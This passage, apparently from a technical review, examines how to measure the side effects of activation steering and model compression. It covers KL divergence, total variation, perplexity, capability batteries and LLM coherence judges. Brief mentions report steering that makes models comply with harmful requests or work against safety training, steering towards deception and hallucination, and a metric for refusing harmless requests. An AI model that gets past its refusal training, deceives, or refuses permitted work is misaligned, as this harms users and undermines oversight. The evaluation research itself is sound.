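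The comparison used five collections of text. One consisted of actual Wikipedia articles. The original model wrote the other four, one each in response to maths problems, exam questions, a partly Portuguese mixture of the two, and the openings of Wikipedia articles. Each altered copy then predicted the same text by teacher forcing.

Total variation can be read almost directly as the flip rate, the share of top tokens that changed. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of the copies. If the average total variation is 0.08, about 8 percent of the top tokens have probably changed.

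The definition of total variation doesn't guarantee this. A flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. In the cat example that gap is 0.2, so moving 0.1 from "mat" to "sofa" produces a tie at 0.4. Felicio derived an upper limit on the flip rate from this, but the copies typically had only 16 percent of the flips possible under that limit. The ratio near one must therefore come from the way compression spreads its effects over tokens. Felicio predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3 percent by adding random noise to the original models' logits, which suggests that most compression affects predictions much as random noise does.

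The square root of the KL divergence should be used to compare small changes in probability, because it grows roughly in proportion to them. Suppose an intervention moves 0.02 of probability from "mat" to "sofa". The total variation is 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.0010. Moving 0.04 instead doubles the total variation but about quadruples the KL divergence, to 0.0041. Whatever probability one token loses, another must gain, so for small changes the gains and losses in the KL formula nearly cancel, and what remains grows with the square of the change.

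The gap between the top two tokens, meanwhile, shifts in simple proportion to the change. Twice the disturbance can overturn gaps twice as wide, and if narrow gaps of different widths are about equally common, it produces about twice as many flips. Flips therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

However, the factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A reported KL divergence of 0.04 has a square root of 0.2, so it could mean that between 2.6 and 11 percent of top tokens had changed.

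Most of this variation arises because reports average KL divergence over all tokens before the square root is taken. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL divergence of 0.01, one with 0.01 at every token and the other with 1 at a single token and zero at the rest. The average of the individual square roots is 0.1 for the even text and 0.01 for the uneven one, so the even text should have about ten times as many flips. Maths solutions resemble the uneven text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Wikipedia articles are closer to the even one. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the change at each token.

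The next table shows how this affects rankings. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller distance.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

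Either measure therefore works for ranking steering strengths on the same model and text. Total variation is better for comparing figures from different papers, although few papers report it.

The square-root rule fails under severe quantization because the flip rate can't exceed 100 percent, while KL divergence has no upper limit. At two bits per weight, 94 to 100 percent of top tokens flipped and KL divergence reached 8 to 18 nats. Total variation, which has the same upper limit as the flip rate, still gave a fair estimate of the flip rate. Any of the four measures would reveal damage this large.

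Felicio also registered predictions before collecting new data. On Python programs, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. Three of the predictions about KL divergence failed for at least half of the models. On three models outside the original study, the ratio stayed in its earlier range for 37 of 38 copies made with standard quantization software, though for one model it fell to about 0.91 on code.

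Speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a smaller one propose tokens, provided a practical test. When the large model always picks its most likely token, it accepts a proposal only if that token is also the smaller model's most likely one. Total variation under teacher forcing predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4 percent, even though the models were continuing their own text during decoding.

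Felicio makes the claim only about decisions, not about quality. The clearest evidence for that limit comes from two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one had lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8. A changed token counts equally towards the flip rate whether it replaces one harmless wording with another or spoils a calculation.

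The ratio near one may not hold for models altered by steering, ablation or unlearning. It seems to depend on disturbances that resemble random noise, and Felicio warns that fine-tuned models need their own check. A steering vector pushes predictions in a chosen direction, so its effects could be far from random. The simplest remedy is to count top-token flips directly, which takes the same two passes as computing total variation.

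### A limit on total variation during training

Clark uses total variation to prevent damage during training instead of looking for it afterwards. AntiPaSTO, the honesty-steering method described in the previous section, learns its intervention by gradual adjustment. At each token $t$ of the training text, it compares the steered model's prediction with the original's and allows a total variation of up to

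$$\theta_t = 0.3\sqrt{H_t + 0.1}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the original model's prediction, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more tokens. The limit is about 0.09 at zero entropy and 0.43 at two nats, which corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Steering can therefore change the prediction most where several continuations make sense, and only slightly where just one does. The prediction for the sentence about the cat has an entropy of 1.03 nats and a limit of 0.32, so swapping "mat" and "sofa" would be acceptable even though it changes the top token.

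Training adds no penalty for a token within its limit. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises more and more steeply and grows without bound as total variation approaches 1. The method then gives the worst tokens extra weight when it combines the penalties, so that a few badly damaged predictions aren't averaged away.

When Clark removed the limit on Gemma-3-1B, the average steering score over three training runs fell from 21.4 to 5.2, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 3.8. The score rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in unwanted ways, including on unrelated control questions. The drop is good evidence that the limit helps this method learn useful steering, but only indirect evidence about coherence, since nobody graded the models' writing for this comparison.

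An appendix to the paper makes a stronger claim, that the limit also bounds perplexity:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{steered}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}} \le e^{2\bar\theta}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average limit. The proof sketch assumes that if total variation is at most $\varepsilon$, no token's log probability can change by more than about $2\varepsilon$. This is false for rare tokens. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and steering cuts the rare token to 0.0002. The total variation is just under 0.02, well inside the limit of 0.13 for this position. By the proof's reasoning, no log probability should have moved by more than 0.04 nats. But whenever the rare token does occur, its negative log probability is higher by ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

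The claim still fails when averaged over a long text. If steering cuts the rare token's probability to one in ten billion, total variation is still no more than 0.02. But on text where tokens occur as often as the original model predicts, the average negative log probability rises by 0.36 nats, above the formula's limit of 0.27. An even smaller probability would raise it further, because the logarithm has no lower limit. A limit on total variation can bound perplexity only if the tokens that occur also have a minimum probability.

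Clark prefers total variation to KL divergence partly because it has an upper limit and is easy to interpret, which is true. Another reason Clark gives is that training cannot exploit total variation by pushing rare tokens to extremes. But pushing a rare token's probability towards zero barely changes total variation, while KL divergence weighted by the original model's probabilities grows without limit. A tester who wants to know whether steering has made some correct tokens nearly impossible therefore needs KL divergence or perplexity as well.

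The appendix correctly bounds the chance that the two models' whole replies differ at all, but the bound is of little practical use. When the models' random choices are matched as closely as possible, this chance is at most the sum of the per-token limits. Each limit is at least 0.09, so for any reply longer than eleven tokens the sum exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative.

### Which text to score

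Papers on steering use "perplexity" for two different measurements. The first is how well the altered model predicts natural text, and the second is how well the original model predicts a reply written by the altered model.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered six models to judge arguments by their logical form, so that an implausible conclusion would not make a valid argument seem invalid. Their method blends the model's activations with activations typical of abstract arguments about A and B. A strength of 1 would fully replace the model's activations at the final token. To check fluency, they measured perplexity on natural text from the web in ten languages. Perplexity rose by no more than 5 percent (about 0.05 nats per token) at the strengths that worked best, about 0.4 to 0.6, and by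 more than 10 percent at 0.8 and above.

Maraia and colleagues conclude that steering at the best strengths leaves the models' ability to generate text intact. Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion, because teacher forcing keeps a steered model's own mistakes from affecting its later predictions.

Scoring the model's own output includes the effects of such mistakes. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed models to be dishonest or dismissive and then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the steered model's reply, they computed

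$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s, q)$$

where $p$ is the unsteered model's probability, $q$ is now the user's question and $s$ is an instruction to behave well. The exponential of $H$ is the perplexity. A low value means that the reply resembles what the unsteered model would write under good instructions. Herbster and colleagues also computed the value for the unsteered model's own replies, as a baseline.

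A bad reply can still have low perplexity under the original model, because both models can easily predict repetitive text once the repetition has begun. Suppose a steered model writes a strange five-token phrase and repeats it until the reply is 200 tokens long. The original model might have a loss of 3 nats on each of the first five tokens. If it then gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99, its loss on the other 195 totals about 2 nats. The average loss is 0.085 nats per token and the perplexity is 1.09, far lower than for ordinary prose.

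Perplexity can also be low for other reasons. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) found that perplexity was near the baseline for a small model that often wrote incoherently or in the wrong language. Perplexity fell below the baseline when steering made models comply with harmful requests. Vu and Nguyen suggest that compliant text was more predictable to the unsteered models than refusals were. A fall in perplexity may therefore reflect a change in content, with no gain in fluency.

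Herbster and colleagues scored only the first 50 tokens of each reply to make replies of different lengths comparable. This also reduces the advantage of long loops, but it leaves out the rest of the reply. In one of their settings, strong steering lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so the score covered only about the first twentieth of the text.

A separate test measured repetition in conversations of five or ten turns. Its measures included the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had appeared before. Adding the same vector at every token led to the most repetition, while methods that changed only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary led to less. Unsteered models also repeated themselves more as conversations went on, so these figures also need an unsteered baseline.

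Repetitive text can spoil a comparison even when the original model wrote it. In a trial run, Felicio gave chat models plain text to continue without the chat template, and nearly all the Gemma models' continuations repeated more than half of their four-token sequences. On this text, the number of flips for a given square root of KL divergence fell by about a factor of ten. Felicio discarded the text, and the study's software now rejects any collection if more than 10 percent of its texts are repetitive.

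## The case for testing skills and reading free text

People use language models for what they write, so the most direct test of an altered model is to give it tasks and examine the results. The checks described so far don't do this. A model could pass both a forced-format probe and a comparison on supplied text and still go wrong halfway through a calculation.

### What a capability battery contains

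The tester picks some standard tests and runs them on the original model, then switches on the intervention and runs them again with the same questions, chat template and rule for choosing tokens. The difference in scores estimates what the intervention cost. These five tests are common choices:

| Test | Task | What it is meant to measure | How a program marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each | Knowledge | Compares the chosen option with the key |
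| GSM8K | School word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | Worked reasoning | Extracts the final number from a written solution |
| MATH | Competition mathematics at five levels of difficulty | Worked reasoning | Extracts the final answer from a written solution |
| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a reply without commas | Following instructions | Runs the check on the reply |
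| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without options | Recall | Looks for an accepted answer in a short reply |

MMLU is often scored as a forced-format test. Only the ranking of the four letters counts, so the score ignores answer mass. Suppose a damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.01, the other three letters 0.002 each, and gibberish the remaining 0.984. It gets the same credit as a model that gives the correct letter 0.97. MMLU scored this way is a better check of knowledge than answer mass, because it compares answers with a key, but a worse check of whether the model can produce valid output.

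In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and measured the effect with questionnaires. They used MMLU to check capability and report that the models kept it at relative steering strengths up to 0.20. But they took both the questionnaire ratings and the MMLU results from logits, so neither measurement required a steered model to write a sentence, and the results don't show how the models would write at those strengths.

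Tests that require writing can also give misleading results. A reply that repeats one lower-case word 200 times contains no commas or capitals, so it satisfies two of IFEval's conditions. GSM8K and MATH are harder to pass by accident, but a correct solution still fails if the scoring program can't find the answer in it.

A test battery can also be too coarse to reveal partial damage. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B to make its moral judgments more or less sensitive to circumstances, such as whether the person in danger is a relative. They then ran MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description) and ETHICS (a test of moral judgment). Scores fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, which they call modest. The damage may be modest, but average scores can't establish that. If steering cut a model's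 score in one MMLU subject from 65 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and all 57 subjects counted equally, the overall score would fall by only 0.7 points. Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they did in the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues studied.

### SteerScope

The broadest battery for steered models is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues built because earlier evaluations each covered only some of the possible side effects. It has 15 metrics. One measures whether the steered model expresses the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well the steering carries over to other languages, how much of its effect remains with less training data, and how much the effect depends on which training examples the method happens to get. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

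| Side-effect metric | Source of the score |
|---|---|
| Fluency; relevance to the instruction | GPT-4o-mini grades replies of up to 128 tokens |
| MMLU; SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks | Logits of the candidate answers |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; two scores for social bias from a test called BBQ | Logits of the candidate answers |
| MATH, easiest level only; IFEval | A program marks replies of up to 1,024 tokens |
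| Compliance with harmful requests; refusal of harmless ones | Llama-3.1-8B grades replies of up to 150 tokens |

Five of the eleven metrics are therefore forced-format tests, and the model has to write for the other six.

Yang and colleagues used the suite to compare 23 methods on 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Eight methods compute an intervention without training it, for example by subtracting one average activation from another. Nine train the intervention directly, and two use an auxiliary network that generates one from a description of the concept. The other four are baselines that don't intervene on activations. Two of these use prompting, and two train the model's weights.

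To combine the side effects, they take the drop in each metric from the original model to the steered one, divide by the metric's range, and average:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{original}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ and $s_j$ is its range, which is 2 for fluency and relevance and 1 for the rest. The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by a tenth of their range on average.

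Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. One of the most effective methods was A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) designed in *Steer Like the LLM* to imitate what a prompt does to a model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. At the strength Yang and colleagues chose for it, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

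The main baseline was a prompt. Another language model turned each concept into a short instruction, which went in front of the user's question. No activation method expressed concepts more strongly than this baseline without also causing more side effects. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting, but it also caused more side effects.

The result could depend on counting all eleven metrics equally, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, for both models, no method beat the prompting baseline on both effect and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 88.6 percent for the smaller model and 92.1 percent for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two skills might therefore have reason to prefer another method.

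However, an average of eleven metrics is a poor way to detect breakdown. If a model's fluency fell from 2 to 0 and nothing else changed, $D$ would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is less than A-PSR's side effects. In practice other metrics would fall too, but the five that rely on logits might not fall much. The score for compliance with harmful requests could even improve, since gibberish is unlikely to count as harmful advice.

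The separate metrics also ranked the methods differently. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and stronger on the larger, though rankings by refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model already fails many of the harder questions, so its score has little room to drop. The original model therefore needs to be able to pass most of a test.

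Some weak interventions improved a score. On the smaller model, for example, certain steering vectors raised MMLU accuracy, but the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors. This suggests that the gains depended on the vectors' direction and were not a general effect of mild disturbance. If a test shows no loss at a low strength, damage and improvement may be offsetting each other.

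### The same steering in other languages

Most checks use English prompts. Yang and colleagues also steered the models on matching prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each result with the original model in the same language. The table shows four methods on the smaller model, with all figures on the 0-to-2 scale. DiffMean is the ordinary steering vector, the difference between two average activations. HyperSteer is one of the methods with an auxiliary network.

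| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

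With HyperSteer, the model expressed concepts about equally well in every language, but it lost nearly three times as much fluency outside English. Of the 13 methods with a worthwhile effect on this model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. On the larger model, the counts were 14 and ten out of 15. An experimenter who tuned the strength of a steering vector on English prompts could easily miss this damage.

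### Why one zero sinks the score

SteerScope needs a single number to choose the strength at which to compare methods. It takes the number from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, and calculates it for each reply as the harmonic mean of concept expression $C$, instruction relevance $I$ and fluency $F$:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Each grade is 0, 1 or 2, and the score $O$ is the harmonic mean of the grades. A reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, slightly below its ordinary average of 1.67. The harmonic mean approaches zero as any grade approaches zero, so $O$ counts as zero whenever one grade is zero. A reply that is full of the concept and on topic but unreadable, with grades of 2, 2 and 0, has an ordinary average of 1.33 but scores 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by expressing the concept strongly.

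Calculating the harmonic mean for each reply before averaging across replies matters because averaging first can hide failures. Suppose one reply is fluent and on topic but lacks the concept, and another has the concept and is on topic but is unreadable. Both score 0, so their average is 0. If the tester averaged the grades first, they would be 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, and the harmonic mean would be 1.2.

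The score works for its purpose, finding a strength that steers without ruining the text, but not as a test for breakdown, because a healthy model that ignores the concept also scores 0. The best score can also come with noticeable damage. For S-PSR, a version of A-PSR that acts at one layer, the strength with the best score lowered the smaller model's fluency on English prompts by 0.38 points. A tester who wants to know whether the model still works is better off looking at fluency and relevance separately.

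### The cost of so many replies

SteerScope grades replies to ten instructions for each of 500 concepts, or 5,000 replies at every steering strength. Many of the methods have 14 strengths to try, so testing one of them on one model takes 70,000 replies. Each reply gets three grades, so the judge runs 210,000 times. Few people who only want to check a steering vector would run an evaluation this large.

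To save compute, Yang and colleagues ran the more demanding tests, such as MATH and IFEval, on a subset of 50 concepts. They used the same 50 for every method and strength, except for full retraining of the weights, which had its own set of 20. For each concept, they also gave every method and strength the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't favor one method, and a smaller sample is enough to compare two settings.

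Fixed questions still leave some noise. The models in SteerScope choose their tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Each concept's vector is also tested on only 20 MMLU questions, so one answer moves its score by five percentage points. Averaging over 500 concepts reduces this noise, but an experimenter testing a single vector needs many more questions and a statistical test of the difference in scores.

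### Coherence judges

Exact marking works only for tasks with definite answers. For stories, advice and explanations, testers usually ask a second language model to grade the text. Heyman and Vandeputte adapted a widely used prompt from earlier work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The judge sees the question and the answer and replies with a number from 0 to 100. Three anchor points define the scale:

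- 0 means that the answer makes no sense and isn't even valid English.
- 50 means that it "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused" and rambles.
- 100 means that the model clearly understood the question, with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion.

Like the grading instructions in *Persona Vectors in Games*, the prompt allows full marks for an incorrect answer. This is hard to reconcile with the anchor for 100, because a hallucination is a kind of incorrect answer. If a fluent reply gives the wrong birthplace for Marie Curie, judges might disagree about whether to deduct points.

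Some of Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments steered models to answer in other languages. Under the anchor for 0, a perfect reply in Hindi would have failed the requirement for valid English, so they changed the wording to "a valid language" for those tests.

The same experiments show that a coherence score can fall even in an unaltered model. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models ordinary requests with and without an added instruction, such as to avoid commas or answer in a particular language. The instruction lowered average coherence by 1.8 to 9.0 points. A judge may give a reply written entirely in capitals a lower score just because it looks odd. To tell damage from an unusual style, a tester can prompt the original model for the same style and compare its coherence score with the steered model's.

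A judge can also catch problems that a rule-based test misses. Heyman and Vandeputte trained two versions of A-PSR to make Gemma-2-9B follow format instructions that were absent from the prompt. The two versions satisfied the checking program almost equally often, 71.9 and 71.3 percent of the time, but their coherence scores were 82.3 and 95.1, respectively.

With judges, researchers can also compare methods whose strengths have different units. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until average coherence was close to 80, then measured how strongly the model showed traits such as sycophancy. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary steering vector scored 49.8 out of 100 for the traits, and S-PSR scored 98.8. When coherence was matched to that of prompting, the scores fell to 30.2 and 74.7, while prompting scored 95.7. S-PSR therefore looks better than prompting at a coherence of 80 but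 much worse at prompting's own level. An average of 80 can also describe different models, such as one whose replies are all slightly confused and one that gives four perfect replies for every reply of gibberish.

SteerScope takes its judge's prompts for fluency, relevance and concept expression from AxBench, whose developers had five people each grade 30 steered replies. The judge's grades correlated with people's at 0.58, and people's grades correlated with each other's at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which Yang and colleagues take as support for it. But a correlation of 0.58 means that one set of grades accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Averaging over thousands of replies reduces random errors but not a shared bias, such as a dislike of terse answers.

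### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak (2025) ran a larger test of coherence under steering in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits, deception, stock characters such as pirates, and famous people such as Albert Einstein. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

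The grades came from a forced-format probe applied to the judge, GPT-4.1. The judge had to reply with a single token, and the program combined the probabilities of the number tokens among the 20 most likely. If numbers received less than 0.25 of the probability in total, or the judge refused, the grade was treated as missing. This guards against meaningless grades, but it could also make a broken model's average too high. If the judge tends to comment on gibberish rather than give it a number, the worst replies drop out of the average.

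Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. By the anchors described above, a coherence score of 49.3 would describe a confused, rambling answer, though Bas and Novak wrote their own rubrics, which may not match those anchors exactly. They report that steered models often dropped the user's question to display the steered behaviour, repeated themselves or wrote sentences that didn't follow from one another.

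These averages depend heavily on the steering strengths included. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero as strength increased. They describe the figures as aggregates over all trials. If those trials include the highest strengths, an experimenter who stopped at 2 or 3 would have got much better results. Most of the steered behaviours also peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined.

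The type of behaviour mattered too. For personality traits, steering matched prompting, with behaviour scores of 90.8 and 87.9. For playing famous people, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to play someone like Marie Curie. However, they used one layer for all 50 behaviours, so another layer might have worked better for some.

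One of the target behaviours was hallucination, which the relevance rubric penalised, so the model's relevance score fell when steering succeeded in making it invent things. A tester has to check that the judge isn't instructed to count the intended change as damage.

### Accuracy and coherence on the same replies

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured skills and coherence together. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's activations. They chose 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and told the models to reason in writing before answering. Every reply therefore contained text to grade, and MMLU was not a forced-format test here.

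GPT-4o-mini graded each reply's coherence from 1 to 5, on a scale adapted from one for marking test-takers' essays. A 2 means minimal coherence, with some relevant ideas but frequent breakdowns in wording or grammar, and a 4 means mostly coherent. GPT-4o-mini also graded how well each reply showed the requested behaviour, again from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
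|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| with prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| with Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| with both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unaltered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| with prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| with Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| with both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Both checks revealed severe damage to the smaller model. The larger model is a better argument for using both, because a tester who relied on the judge alone could have accepted it. Under Auto Steer, its average coherence rating was close to "mostly coherent", but its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than the unaltered model's.

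The damage also varied with the behaviour being steered. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8 percent, while steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7 percent. Prompting for the same behaviours did little harm, so Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage to steering rather than to the behaviours themselves. They used the same 171 questions for every method, which makes these comparisons fairer than separate samples would.

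Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting failures. The models had to mark their final answer with a tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply without one as wrong. They found that missing tags went along with incoherent text, so in most such cases there was probably no good answer to recover. Even so, counting untagged replies separately from wrong answers would show how much each contributed to the loss.

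Across individual replies, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.30 for both models. Replies with a coherence score of 1 were correct 30 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for those with a score of 5. Sprejer and colleagues infer that incoherence reflects damage to the reasoning itself. The correlation only weakly supports this, because it accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation, and counting untagged replies as wrong would produce some correlation anyway. A correlation this low also makes a coherence grade a poor substitute for checking the answer.

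Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its recommended strength. Most users would get that setting, but the results don't show whether a weaker one would have kept the behaviour without reducing the model's accuracy.

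## Does a forced answer predict how the model writes?

Testers who rely on a forced-format probe assume that if an altered model can still complete "Answer:" with "true" or "false", it can also still write a paragraph. This assumption may be wrong, because the probe measures one prediction after a clean prompt, while a model writing freely must continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

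Suppose an intervention gives the model a 1 percent chance of derailing at each token, and the model never recovers. The share of replies that are still sound after $n$ tokens is $0.99^n$:

| Tokens written | Replies still sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A model with a 1 percent chance of derailing at each token would ruin about seven of every eight 200-token replies, but a single-token probe would show almost nothing wrong. For 90 percent of those replies to stay sound, the chance of derailing would have to be about 1 in 1,900 per token. Detecting a rate that low would require distinguishing an answer mass of 0.9995 from one of 1, and an unaltered model's answer mass can vary by more than that between questions.

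The calculation is also a reason to use the version of the probe in which the model reasons before it answers. After 128 tokens of reasoning, 72 percent of the damaged model's attempts would already have gone wrong. Some of that damage could then show up in the answer mass, unless the model returns to normal when the tester's code writes the start of the answer.

However, real models can recover from an unlikely token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to school maths problems with tokens they would rarely produce, then let them finish. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in ten million, yet it solved almost as many problems from the unlikely opening as from the usual one. The base version, which had no training in following instructions,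 went from solving 70 percent of the problems to 55 percent. These models were unaltered, though. Steering pushes a model again at every token and may also damage its ability to recover, so the question needs evidence from altered models.

### Disagreement in healthy models

Forced and written answers can differ even in an unaltered model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happened in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and shuffled the options ten times. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the reply. They then let the model write its reply and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. On the survey questions, the classifier's labels matched human labels 99 percent of the time.

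The two answers to the survey questions differed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama-2-7B, and the rate fell to 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. These are the results for MMLU:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
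| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Two sets of answers can be similarly accurate and still differ. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the two accuracies are less than a point apart, but about one answer in seven differs.

Refusals caused part of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, although its first-token probabilities still favoured a letter. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Llama-2-70B's first-token choice was C about 85 percent of the time when the instructions included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", and 32 percent when they told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

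Wang and colleagues used no prefill, so some of their mismatches probably come from wordy openings such as "Sure", which the prefill tested by Cappelletti and colleagues is designed to prevent. The forced answer also matches the written one more often in newer models, at least on simple questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer multiple-choice questions about 240 reading passages, using only short notes on each passage. Whenever a program could find a letter in the written reply, it was the letter with the highest probability.

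The problem returned with a more complicated prompt. Guo and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers with the same short note would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B nearly always began by answering the quoted question, and its median answer mass on the five numbers was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. In one case its full reply was "A" on the first line and "50" on the second, so it did give a permitted answer after answering the quoted question.

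The model was working properly. When the experimenters deleted the instruction in the quoted question, the three Qwen3 models no longer began their answers with a letter. The prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about" also worked, raising Qwen3-4B's median answer mass to 0.999. For all nine models tested with the original prompt, median answer mass was below 0.5 without the prefill and above 0.5 with it.

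The forced answer was also more informative. Guo and colleagues checked the forecasts against whether the model, working from the note, had answered correctly. They measured the chance that a passage the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the prefill, the Qwen3 models averaged 0.615 when the forecast used the probabilities of all five numbers. Across those models and Llama-3-8B, the numbers the models wrote freely scored 0.077 lower on average. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages. Written answers are the right standard for what users will see, but they can hide differences that remain in the probabilities.

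### Steered models

As steering gets stronger, a model's text can become unreliable while it is still readable. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The steering vectors targeted a summary's topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5.

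Beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, quality dropped substantially in every model. The models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the source when steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Toxicity steering, which works against safety training, caused damage at lower strengths, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deteriorated at strengths above 1. Larger models deteriorated less.

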